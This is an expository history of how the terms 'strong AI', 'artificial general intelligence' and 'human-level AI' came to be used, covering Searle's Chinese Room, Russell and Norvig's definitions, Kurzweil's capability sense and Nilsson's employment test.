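# What "strong AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "machine consciousness" meant in the 2000s, and why researchers disagreed

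## The AI field and its vocabulary at the start of the 2000s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. By 2000 it was almost 50 years old, and most of its researchers worked on one kind of problem at a time, such as recognising speech, planning deliveries or finding patterns in databases. A minority wanted to build a machine with the breadth of a human mind, or one with a mind in the full sense. They called this "strong AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "machine consciousness", but none of these terms had an agreed meaning.

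### The original goal and the turn to specialised problems

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They thought the main obstacle was writing the programs, rather than the speed or memory of computers.

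So the aim was general from the start, and it concerned what machines do. The proposal uses the word "simulate" and does not include consciousness among its topics, so a reader can accept all of it without believing that the finished machine would understand or feel anything.

For about the first fifteen years, AI researchers worked mostly on puzzles, games and tightly controlled laboratory set-ups. *Applications and Specializations* (Nilsson, 2009) gives two reasons for the shift to practical applications in the early 1970s. AI methods had become strong enough for realistic problems to seem within reach, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the US Department of Defense, a main sponsor, to make sure that basic research was relevant to military needs. Success with applications then encouraged researchers to specialise in branches such as computer vision and language processing.

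There was also a technical reason. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI, and his survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". A general-purpose program has to search through possible combinations of facts and steps, and their number grows explosively as the program's store of knowledge grows. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders and twenty items in more than two billion billion, so faster computers do little to offset this growth. The programs that worked did so because their developers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one domain. Lighthill's example was DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of chemistry to infer the structure of compounds from laboratory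 measurements.

Later writers used "narrow AI" for programs of this sort, which perform well in one specialised area. The best-known ones in the 1980s were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) repeats a story about one of them, the medical program MYCIN. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, entered the case of a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, and MYCIN accepted it. Nobody had given the program the rule that men do not get pregnant, because no physician would have thought of that as expertise. Researchers called such programs "brittle" because they fail outside their area, and sometimes inside it, on problems that any adult could handle.

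Researchers disagreed about whether the turn to specialised solutions had been good for the field. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that some saw it as a mistake and many others as a sign that the field had matured. Wang himself firmly believed it was a mistake. Some hoped that enough specialised solutions would eventually yield a general one, but he thought this would fail because a specialised solution mixes general principles with tricks that work only in its own domain, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

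### AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period in which disappointment with AI leads sponsors to withdraw money and companies to lose interest. Britain had one after Lighthill's survey. The academic establishment, including the funding body, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to the introduction to the archived text of Lighthill and colleagues. Respected scientists had written to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing such forecasts with the record of earlier ones.

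In a debate with Lighthill at the Royal Institution, McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who worked on fluids himself, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, reprints McCarthy's account of the exchange and calls Lighthill's pessimism about AI unfounded in hindsight.

The American winter followed the boom in expert systems. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion at the national AI conference of 1984, where Drew McDermott of Yale sketched a worst case in which the large government programmes fail, the start-ups close, funding stops and everybody renames their projects. He thought this unlikely, but much of it happened. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers built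 for the programming language AI researchers favoured, to 1987. Between 1987 and 1989 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for basic AI and for Strategic Computing, its large applied programme, from $47 million to $31 million. Nilsson adds, however, that Carnegie Mellon University's share for speech and self-driving vehicles rose in the same period.

Roger Schank, another speaker on the 1984 panel, feared instead that expectations were too low. He complained that money for products was drawing people away from the hard scientific problems, and that students were starting to think a doctorate meant building one more expert system. The AI winter did not reverse this shift. According to Nilsson, researchers made fewer bold predictions and were increasingly satisfied with adding bits of intelligence to databases, interfaces and search tools. Some also dropped the "AI" label because,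 according to *AI By Any Other Name* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 2005), using it had become the best way to kill a product.

### Four questions about one machine

People arguing about intelligent machines in the 2000s often failed to distinguish four questions: whether a machine can perform a given task, whether it can perform many kinds of task, whether it understands what it is doing, and whether it has experiences.

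In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games, the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. It could do the task it was built for, but it lacked breadth, since it could not diagnose an illness or hold a conversation. Whether it understood chess is harder to answer, because people disagree about what would count as understanding. Some would say that reliably choosing good moves is enough, others that the machine only shuffled symbols which meant something to its engineers and to Kasparov. Nearly everyone would say that Deep Blue felt nothing when it lost the first game, but a record of the moves could not show whether they are right.

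An answer to one question does not carry over to the next. Most people grant that a dog has experiences, and no dog plays chess. A program that could do a thousand jobs might leave a sceptic exactly as doubtful about its understanding as Deep Blue did. (The gap between performing and understanding is where the philosopher John Searle aimed his 1980 argument against what he called strong AI.)

Wang divides breadth into what a system can do and what it can learn to do. He holds that only the second measures intelligence, because an engineer can build a system that solves a fixed list of test problems and nothing else.

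The best-known attempt to avoid these difficulties is the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He declined to answer it by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, since that would turn it into an opinion poll, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends written questions and reads written replies, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell whether a person or a computer is answering. Because the questions can be about anything, the test requires considerable breadth as well as conversational skill. It does not examine understanding or experience separately from what the machine writes, and people disagreed about whether this was a strength or a defect.

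Turing also did not think that failing the test would prove much, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. In a passage that Wang (2007) quotes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Turing called this a strong objection but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. A pass would therefore still count in the machine's favor.

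Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls consciousness a "mongrel concept", meaning that the one word covers several different things. One is phenomenal consciousness, or experience, which is what it is like to be in a given state. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block gives the examples of seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and being in pain, and adds that hearing a sound from the left is a different experience from hearing it from the right. Another is access-consciousness, which is defined by function. Information is conscious in this sense when a system can use it to reason and to guide speech and action.

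An engineer can try to build the functions. A chess program that kept track of its own search, reported why it had rejected a move and used that report in planning the next one would have something like access to its own states. The engineer's tests would not show whether there was also anything it is like to be that program. Access and experience are distinct concepts, but this does not show that either ever occurs without the other. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, compares them to the concepts of water and H2O, and allows that both may turn out to refer to the same thing in the brain.

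### Who took part, and what they wanted from a name

Most academics worked on specialised problems and were content with plain "AI", which they needed as a name that covered all their specialities. Tim Menzies, who edited a journal issue on the state of the field in 2003, had meant to celebrate its coming of age but decided he was five to ten years late because AI had already become routine. One of his undergraduate assistants, who was no expert in machine learning, had mentioned in passing that he or she had run some data through four different learning programs. At a conference in 1999, Nils Nilsson had warned that neighbouring disciplines might pull AI apart because its applications were succeeding. Menzies was more confident because he thought the long-term goal of general human intelligence would hold the field together. A good part of the mainstream had therefore postponed the Dartmouth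 aim rather than given it up. Others expected less. Terry Winograd, a pioneer of language-understanding programs, told the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's in 2007 that the world would fill with "somewhat intelligent" systems that would not converge on human-like intelligence.

Some senior researchers thought the field had postponed work on general-purpose systems for long enough. Wang dates their calls for a return to this work to roughly 2004 to 2007, when people used the field's anniversaries to review its progress. Several preferred the term "human-level AI" because it restated the field's original goal and let them stay within the discipline they had helped to found.

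Small companies and independent researchers had less reason to keep using the old label. Douglas Lenat had left Stanford in 1984 to build Cyc, a hand-written store of the kind of common-sense knowledge MYCIN lacked, and later ran it from his own company, Cycorp. Ben Goertzel, a researcher and company founder, took up the term "artificial general intelligence". People who adopted it wanted to distinguish their work from the specialised programs that, in their view, "AI" had come to mean.

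Futurists needed a name for the milestone they were forecasting. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who was predicting when machines would match and then pass human intelligence, called it "strong AI". Philosophers of mind wanted names for claims, so that they could state a position exactly and then attack or defend it. Searle used "strong AI" for a thesis about minds and programs, so no machine, however capable, could be an example of it.

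Researchers in machine consciousness wanted to distinguish their subject from intelligence. The name "machine consciousness" did that, but it covered both the goal of building the functions that go with consciousness and the goal of building a machine that has experiences.

The groups overlapped, so people in one could easily pick up a term from another without its definition. Wang held a university post and helped to organise the AGI community. Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, published a book in 2006 that Wang lists with Kurzweil's among the popular works optimistic about general-purpose AI.

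### Main events, 1980 to 2009

The dates for the AGI community are those that Wang gives.

- 1980: Searle publishes "Minds, Brains, and Programs", his argument against the strong AI thesis.
- 1982: A review meeting in Britain leads to new public money for AI under the Alvey Programme.
- 1984: McDermott's panel discusses the danger of an "AI winter"; Lenat begins Cyc.
- 1987: The market for Lisp machines collapses.
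- 1988: The US Strategic Computing Initiative cancels new spending on AI.
- 1994: Lenat founds Cycorp in Austin, Texas.
- 1995: Block separates phenomenal consciousness from access-consciousness.
- 1997: Deep Blue defeats Kasparov.
- 1999: A NASA program, Remote Agent, runs a spacecraft for more than a day without ground control.
- 2001: Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin start compiling the book *Artificial General Intelligence*.
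- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2006: Goertzel and Pennachin's book appears; about 40 researchers attend a workshop on AGI.
- 2008: The AGI community holds the first of its own conferences.
- 2009: The AGI community launches a journal.

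## How "strong AI" came to mean two different things

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a view he wanted to refute, that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. By 2005 Ray Kurzweil was using the term for a machine with the full range of human intelligence, and estimating when the hardware for one would cost $1,000. Both uses were current in the 2000s, and a person could consistently believe in "strong AI" in one sense and reject it in the other.

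### Searle's two claims about programs

By the late 1970s some AI researchers were saying that their programs understood English. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

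Searle distinguished two views of what such a program achieves. In what he called "weak" or "cautious" AI, the program is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state and test their theories more precisely. He had no objection to this view. He used "strong AI" for two bolder claims, that the programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, had written in 1963 that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. Searle liked how straightforward they were and took their statement as an example of the kind of claim he was arguing against.

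"Strong" and "weak" therefore described how much someone was claiming. Two researchers could agree about everything a program did while one held the strong view of it and the other the weak view.

### The Chinese Room

Searle tested the claim about understanding by imagining himself doing the computer's work, in a thought experiment now known as the Chinese Room.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. To him the characters are meaningless squiggles.
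2. People outside give him another batch of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those he already has. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They then give him one more batch, with English instructions on which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes.
4. Without his knowing it, they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".
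5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker.
6. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

From outside the room, the Chinese and English answers look equally good, but Searle understands only the English stories. In the Chinese case, he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough to produce understanding, he would understand Chinese. Since he does not, a computer that has only the program does not understand Chinese either.

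Searle said that his argument applied to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, not just Schank's programs, because a person could always follow the rules without knowing what the symbols meant. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has no reason to abandon it when programs improve. In Kurzweil's later sense of the term, however, every such improvement brings "strong AI" closer.

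Searle admitted that his case against the claim that programs explain human understanding was weaker. He wrote that he had not shown it to be false that a person who understands English is also manipulating formal symbols, only more of them. But he thought the example made this incredible, and he saw no reason offered by anyone to believe that his understanding of English had anything to do with a program.

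He also anticipated the objection that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed that it does, since he understood English well, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. But his argument needed only some clear cases of understanding and some clear cases of its absence. We might say, without meaning it literally, that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He held that the computer's understanding was zero, like the door's, and not merely partial, like his understanding of German.

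Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines and wrote that only a machine could think. He believed that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program alone does not supply them. He wrote that strong AI had little to teach anyone about thinking because "it is not about machines but about programs". In the sense that later became popular, "strong AI" refers to a machine.

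Earlier writers had described people following instructions they did not understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess in 1948, written steps that a person could follow without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. A character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

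### The systems reply

Searle presented the example to AI researchers, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. According to the reply he associated with Berkeley, the man in the room does not understand the stories, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head, so that he can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system cannot understand it either, since it is just a part of him.

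A defender can say that the man now contains two largely separate subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only a rule about which squiggle follows which. In his view, the only motive for saying that the Chinese subsystem understands was that it passes the Turing test. But whether passing the test is good evidence of understanding was in dispute, so he thought the reply begged the question. He added that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for a mind, many things that nobody thinks have minds would have them.

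The memorising step is less decisive than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Even if the man does not understand Chinese, something inside him might. The philosopher David Cole made a similar point in 1984 with a thought experiment about the reverse case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose each of Cole's neurons were conscious. None of them understands English, so they might wrongly find it absurd that their joint activity could produce someone who does. This does not show that the Chinese subsystem understands anything, but it suggests that a component's opinion is poor evidence about the system, even if the component has memorised the whole program. The remaining disagreement is about whether a program that behaves exactly as if it understood would need anything more in order to understand. The Chinese room appeals to our intuitions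 about that question but does not settle it.

The journal printed the argument with 27 commentaries, and the psychologist Steven Pinker counted well over 100 published articles on it by the mid-1990s. The computer scientist Pat Hayes joked that cognitive science was the ongoing research project of refuting Searle. So by the 2000s "strong AI" was an established term in philosophy, with a large literature that depended on its original definition.

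Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding, but he later put more emphasis on consciousness. When Almond (2009), in *John Searle*, asked him whether a computer can think, he said that it depended on what one meant by "computer" and "think", and took "thinking" to mean conscious thought. In 2010 he said the Chinese Room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality, the property beliefs and desires have of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the conclusion about consciousness. One could hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Readers who first met the term "strong AI" in Searle's later writing might easily assume that it had always meant a claim about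 conscious machines.

### The textbook version

Many students of AI met the terms in a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the second edition's chapter "Philosophical Foundations", Russell and Norvig (2003) defined the "weak AI hypothesis" as the assertion that machines could act intelligently, or at least act as if they were intelligent. They defined the "strong AI hypothesis" as the assertion that machines that do so are actually thinking rather than simulating thinking.

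Searle's "weak AI" was a claim about using computers to study the mind, while Russell and Norvig's is about what machines could do. Either can be true without the other. Someone might think that no computer will ever act as intelligently as a person and still find computer models useful in psychology. A machine might also act intelligently by methods so unlike ours that psychologists learn nothing from it. Deep Blue, which chose its chess moves partly by examining enormous numbers of positions, was arguably a partial example.

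The difference shows in the objections that Russell and Norvig discuss under weak AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas started from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove. He inferred that machines, being formal systems, are inferior to human minds. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules cannot capture the background of skill and common sense on which people rely. Neither argument is an objection to using computers as research tools. Russell and Norvig rejected both. They replied to Lucas, among other things, that nobody has shown that humans are free of similar limits. They replied to Dreyfus that his criticisms applied to one way of programming computers and that researchers had since dealt with many of them.

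Russell and Norvig wrote that most AI researchers took the weak hypothesis for granted. The hypothesis was about what was possible, and the two did not think machines had already reached human performance in general. Turing had conjectured that by 2000 a program could fool an interrogator 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation, but Russell and Norvig reported that no program had come close to this against trained judges.

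Russell and Norvig's "strong AI" also differs slightly from Searle's. Searle's thesis was that the right program is enough for a mind. Theirs concerns machines that act intelligently, and leaves open whether the program is what makes them think. If engineers built a machine that acted intelligently and had the brain's causal powers in Searle's sense, he would agree that it was thinking. The machine would fit the textbook's strong hypothesis, but Searle would still reject the thesis he called "strong AI". Russell and Norvig's definition also leaves out the claim that the program explains human thought, which is close to what philosophers call computationalism. *Artificial Intelligence* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strong AI as the view that some artificial computation is thought, and computationalism as the view that all thought is computation.

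Russell and Norvig wrote that most AI researchers "don't care about" the strong hypothesis as long as their programs work. They thought the question of whether machines can think was partly about words. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this makes no difference to submarine designers. "Thinking machines" had been a practical possibility for only about 50 years, which they considered too short for English speakers to have settled how "think" applies to machines.

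Russell and Norvig did not entirely dismiss the philosophers' question. They observed that people sometimes judge an artificial thing by its properties, so urea made in a laboratory is real urea, and sometimes by its origin, so a chemically perfect copy of a Château Latour is not Château Latour. Searle had written that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us all wet. They replied that a computer simulation of addition is addition. They said that whether a simulated mind is more like the storm or the addition depends on one's theory of mental states.

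This version was still in use when Kurzweil's book came out. In lecture notes for spring 2005, Montana State University stated the strong AI hypothesis as "machines can actually think" and listed the Chinese Room among the arguments against it.

### Kurzweil's strong and narrow AI

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machines whose intelligence matches or exceeds that of humans. He paired it with "narrow AI" instead of "weak AI". The part on robotics is subtitled "Strong AI". It covers the AI winter and the main techniques of the time, then gives "A Narrow AI Sampler" of applications in fields such as medicine, space exploration and finance, and ends with a section on strong AI.

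Kurzweil briefly defined both terms in an essay for Forbes that August, quoted in *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005). Narrow AI was "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples included programs that route e-mails, diagnose heart disease, land aeroplanes and invest money. Strong AI was "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". This definition sets a slightly different threshold from the book's. It requires breadth and does not mention exceeding humans, although he expected machines to do so later.

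These definitions distinguish narrow from strong AI by the number of things a machine can do at a human level, and neither refers to a mind, understanding or experience. A narrow program can therefore be better than any person at its task, so "narrow" describes a program like Deep Blue more accurately than "weak" does.

Strong AI in this sense was something engineers might build, so Kurzweil could work out what it would require. He estimated that a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could then perform 100 trillion, one hundredth of that, and he expected the full amount to be available for $1,000 by around 2020. For the software, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he planned to get the principles of human intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, and thought it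 reasonable to expect effective models of most of the brain within two decades.

Searle could have accepted all of these figures without changing his position. A computer that reproduced the functions of each brain region might do everything a person does, but he would still deny that its program alone gave it understanding. Likewise, even if Searle was right about programs and minds, that would not show that Kurzweil's machine was impossible or would arrive late. Kurzweil also had views about machine consciousness, which he debated with the computer scientist David Gelernter in 2006, but his definition of strong AI did not depend on them.

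### How a claim became a kind of machine

One can reconstruct the change in meaning in stages, but the old and new senses overlapped for years and no single author clearly made the switch.

In 1980 "strong AI" was the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. People could easily go from there to calling such a computer "a strong AI", and the term would then describe a machine that really has a mind. If people then judge whether a machine has a mind by how much it can do, as many do, "a strong AI" comes to mean a highly capable AI, and they can stop asking whether it has a mind.

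The use of "strong AI" for a research goal also has a basis in Searle's writing. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he put the term in brackets after a phrase about any attempt to create intentionality artificially, which would be a project. In *Scientific American* (1990), he described people who aimed to design programs that would pass the Turing test and would literally be minds. He contrasted them with more cautious researchers and called the two "approaches" strong AI and weak AI. Philosophers would have known which thesis he meant, but a general reader could reasonably have concluded that strong AI was a very ambitious branch of engineering.

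Reference works for general readers can mix the two meanings. Lancaster University's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, an undated glossary entry, lists strong and weak as two types of AI. It credits the term "strong AI" to Searle, then describes it as aiming to produce programs that can truly reason and solve problems. "Truly reason" is close to Searle's meaning, but treating strong AI as a type of AI with an aim follows the later meaning. The entry also leaves out that Searle introduced the term to argue that programming alone could not achieve such an aim.

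Tim Tyler, a commentator on machine intelligence, offers a simpler explanation in *Against Strong AI*, a talk against the term. He suggests that people overheard experts discussing the strong AI hypothesis and could not make much sense of it. They noticed that supporters of machine intelligence were on the "strong" side and sceptics on the "weak" side, and guessed that the words referred to how powerful the machines were. Tyler gives no examples of anyone making this mistake, so his account is a conjecture. It does fit ordinary English usage, in which "strong" more naturally describes a capable chess player than a philosophical hypothesis.

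The meaning of "weak" changed along with that of "strong". For Searle, the weak view was the cautious one, and he had no quarrel with it. Once "strong" meant capable, "weak AI" came to mean a program of limited ability. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, calls the word "weak" needlessly insulting to the people who build such systems, and adds that Deep Blue is a rather strong chess player. He understood Kurzweil's "narrow" as a way around this problem. But he still wanted a different term, because he thought "strong" and "narrow" made a poor pair of opposites and because the new use of "strong" clashed with Searle's.

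Writing in 2011, Goertzel knew the philosophical sense and meant to report it accurately, but his summary shows how far it had moved. He says Searle's hypothesis is that when an intelligent system acts the way something with a mind would, "we should assume it actually has a mind". The strong AI thesis that Searle defined in his 1980 paper was about what follows from running the right program, whereas Goertzel's version is about what to conclude from behaviour. Goertzel also turns a claim about how things are into advice about what to assume, and he leaves out the claim that programs explain human cognition. Calling the thesis "Searle's hypothesis" could also suggest that Searle believed it.

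These differences can affect who agrees with the statement. A machine might hold a conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table. A believer in Searle's strong AI could say that the table is the wrong kind of program and that the machine has no mind, however well it talks. Under Goertzel's wording, we should assume it has one. A person might also adopt Goertzel's rule out of politeness or caution, as Turing thought we do with each other, and have no opinion about whether programs make minds.

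### Three invented machines

Three imaginary machines make the meanings easier to compare. The Worker does every human job at least as well as people do, but understands and experiences nothing. The Feeler has experiences, perhaps something like warmth and discomfort, but can do very little. The Chess Player beats every human at chess but does nothing else, and nobody knows whether it understands the game.

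| Meaning | The Worker | The Feeler | The Chess Player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI thesis (Searle) | Evidence against it, unless the Worker simply has the wrong program | Evidence for it only if the program alone produces the experiences | No evidence until we know whether it understands chess |
| Weak AI (Searle) | A possible tool for studying the mind | A possible tool for studying the mind | A possible tool for studying the mind |
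| Weak AI hypothesis (Russell and Norvig) | Confirms it | Gives it no support | Supports it for chess |
| Strong AI hypothesis (Russell and Norvig) | A counterexample | Not relevant, because the Feeler does not act intelligently | Undecided |
| Strong AI system (Kurzweil) | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow AI (Kurzweil) | No | No | Yes |
| "Weak AI" in loose use, meaning a limited program | No | Yes | Yes |

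The Worker causes the most confusion. Kurzweil would call it strong AI, and probably the most important invention in history, while a philosopher would see it as a reason to think that strong AI is false. They could agree on every fact about the machine and still appear to contradict each other. Someone who took "strong" AI to mean a machine that really thinks, and "weak" AI to mean one that only simulates thinking, might even call the Worker weak AI, although it could replace the entire workforce.

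The Feeler does not fit either meaning of "strong AI" well. It would be a remarkable scientific achievement, and many people would think we had moral duties towards it, but Kurzweil's pair of terms does not cover it because it is not as good as a human at anything. If its experiences came from some special material rather than its program, it would not support the strong AI thesis either. Searle had always allowed that a machine with the right causal powers could have a mind.

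A machine like the Worker may not be possible. Functionalists hold that mental states consist in their causal roles, and many of them would say that a machine which did everything a person does, in the relevant way, would necessarily understand what it was doing. If they are right, the Worker is impossible as described, and any machine that met Kurzweil's definition in that way would also have a mind. The two meanings of "strong AI" would then apply to the same machines, but they would still be different meanings, because it would take a philosophical argument to connect them.

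### The argument on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors argued over what an article called "Strong AI" should be about, in discussions on its talk page between 2005 and 2007. They quarrelled in March 2006 and renamed the article in January 2007. In September 2007, one editor sorted the sources by which meaning they used. The next month, the editors moved the article to the title "Strong AI", using the term in Kurzweil's sense.

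Talk page comments are dated, so they show that both meanings were in use within two years of Kurzweil's book. People who cared about the subject knew of the conflict, and consulting the sources did not immediately resolve it. The need to sort the sources suggests that neither meaning was universal.

The editors' discussions cannot show how common each meaning was. The participants selected themselves, many editors write under pseudonyms, and a few persistent people can decide the outcome. Editors may also prefer a title for an encyclopaedia article for reasons that have little to do with how scientists or philosophers talk. The move of October 2007 is therefore evidence that Kurzweil's sense had become respectable enough to head an article, but poor evidence that philosophers had given up their own.

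Wikipedia may also have influenced the usage it recorded, since people look up terms there before using them. The only reference Tyler gives in his talk about the term is Wikipedia's article on strong AI.

### Whether to keep the term

Tyler recommends avoiding the term "strong AI". He argues that using it for a powerful machine is ambiguous because of Searle's earlier use, and that "strong" is a dreadful synonym for "smart", so one might as well say "intelligent" or "powerful". He considers the term useless for Searle's thesis too, because he thinks the thesis is pointless and that if something walks and quacks like a duck, we might as well call it a duck. He adds that people who use the term give him the impression that they do not really know what they are talking about.

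His objection to the capability sense is good and does not depend on any view about minds. By the mid-2000s, people who meant a machine with human-like breadth could say "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" instead, and nobody would think they were making a claim about understanding.

The objection to Searle's sense is much weaker. Tyler calls the distinction pointless because no experiment could tell a machine that thinks from one that only acts as though it does. But Searle and his critics disagree about whether behaviour settles the matter, so the duck comparison assumes an answer. Tyler also takes Searle to have been recommending the weak hypothesis as the more conservative of two that fit the same evidence. Searle did complain that Schank's work gave the strong claims no support, but he meant the Chinese Room to show that the claim about understanding is false, not just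 unsupported.

There are also practical reasons to keep the philosophical sense. Decades of articles use it, and readers who don't know it will misunderstand them. It also has no obvious replacement. "Computationalism" doesn't work, because a person can think that some computers could have minds without thinking that all human thought is computation. Even people who find the thesis uninteresting need a name for it. Russell and Norvig agreed with Turing that behavior is what matters when building programs, but they kept the term and discussed the philosophers' question at some length.

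They also added a noun to make "the strong AI hypothesis", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a machine. "Strong AI" alone could mean the claim, the machine or the project of building it. During the 2000s writers often used it alone, and readers had to work out the meaning from the context.

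## Two names for the original goal: human-level AI and artificial general intelligence

Senior academics mostly used "human-level AI", while a smaller group of researchers and company founders around Ben Goertzel used "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Neither name implied a claim about minds. Both groups thought they were going back to the goal of the Dartmouth proposal, but they disagreed about how to describe it and whether the field's ordinary work was bringing it closer.

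### Human-level AI, the older name

The phrase "human-level" dates back at least to 1974, when John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford described a program with human-level intelligence as the practical goal of AI and warned that it was not near. According to Nilsson's history of the field, McCarthy saw two ways to reach that goal. Researchers could imitate the brain, but that would have to wait for successes in psychology and neurophysiology. Or they could write programs that behave as intelligent people do, which most of them were already trying. McCarthy expected both to succeed eventually and called the choice "more a race". So he used "human-level" to describe what a program could do, however it worked inside.

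Marvin Minsky made a similar complaint about the field but spoke of "general intelligence". In an interview for *Hal's Legacy*, a book about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he said that only a small community had worked on it and that the rest had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin opened the description of their book *Artificial General Intelligence* with his remarks. Supporters of either name could therefore cite one of the Dartmouth proposers.

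Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey at the research institute SRI, returned to the subject for more than a decade. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) argued that AI was starting to move back from specialised programs to general ones. In *Routes to the Summit*, an abstract for a talk given about fifty years after Dartmouth, he compared the field to a mountaineering expedition in which many climbers had left for "green valleys" to use their equipment on practical problems. The others were turning their attention back to the summit, and most of them accepted that reaching it might take another fifty years.

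Researchers returned to the goal of human-level AI more slowly than Nilsson had expected in 1995. In his lecture to Stanford students, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he reported that little work towards it was under way and asked why.

In 2006 AI Magazine, which the main American AI association publishes, devoted a special issue to human-level intelligence, edited by Nicholas Cassimatis and colleagues. Patrick Winston and Jacob Beal of MIT introduced a separate collection of four papers in *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, and gave the aims as human-like breadth, flexibility and resilience. Goertzel (2007) recalled that five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on the topic. He was pleased that, by his guess, at least 50 people at a conference of 2,000 would now want to talk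 about it.

### Nilsson's employment test

"Human-level" is hard to apply to a machine that is far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at tidying a room. In a 2005 article for AI Magazine, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed measuring human-level intelligence with an "employment test", which he wanted to use in place of the Turing test. He reasoned that people do jobs, so a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do them too. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology and other future technologies, reprints the main passage in *robo habilis*.

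1. Take a list of the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson used America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 entries.
2. For each job, find out whether a machine can do it acceptably.
3. The share of jobs that machines can do is the measure of progress towards human-level AI.

He printed a sample of 22 jobs. They included financial examiner, computer programmer and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor.

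Unlike the Turing test, in which a machine only exchanges text with an interrogator, the employment test also covers physical skills such as handling objects and moving around a kitchen. It also measures partial progress. The Turing test gives little information about a machine that fails, but a rise from 3 per cent to 10 per cent in the share of jobs machines can do shows improvement.

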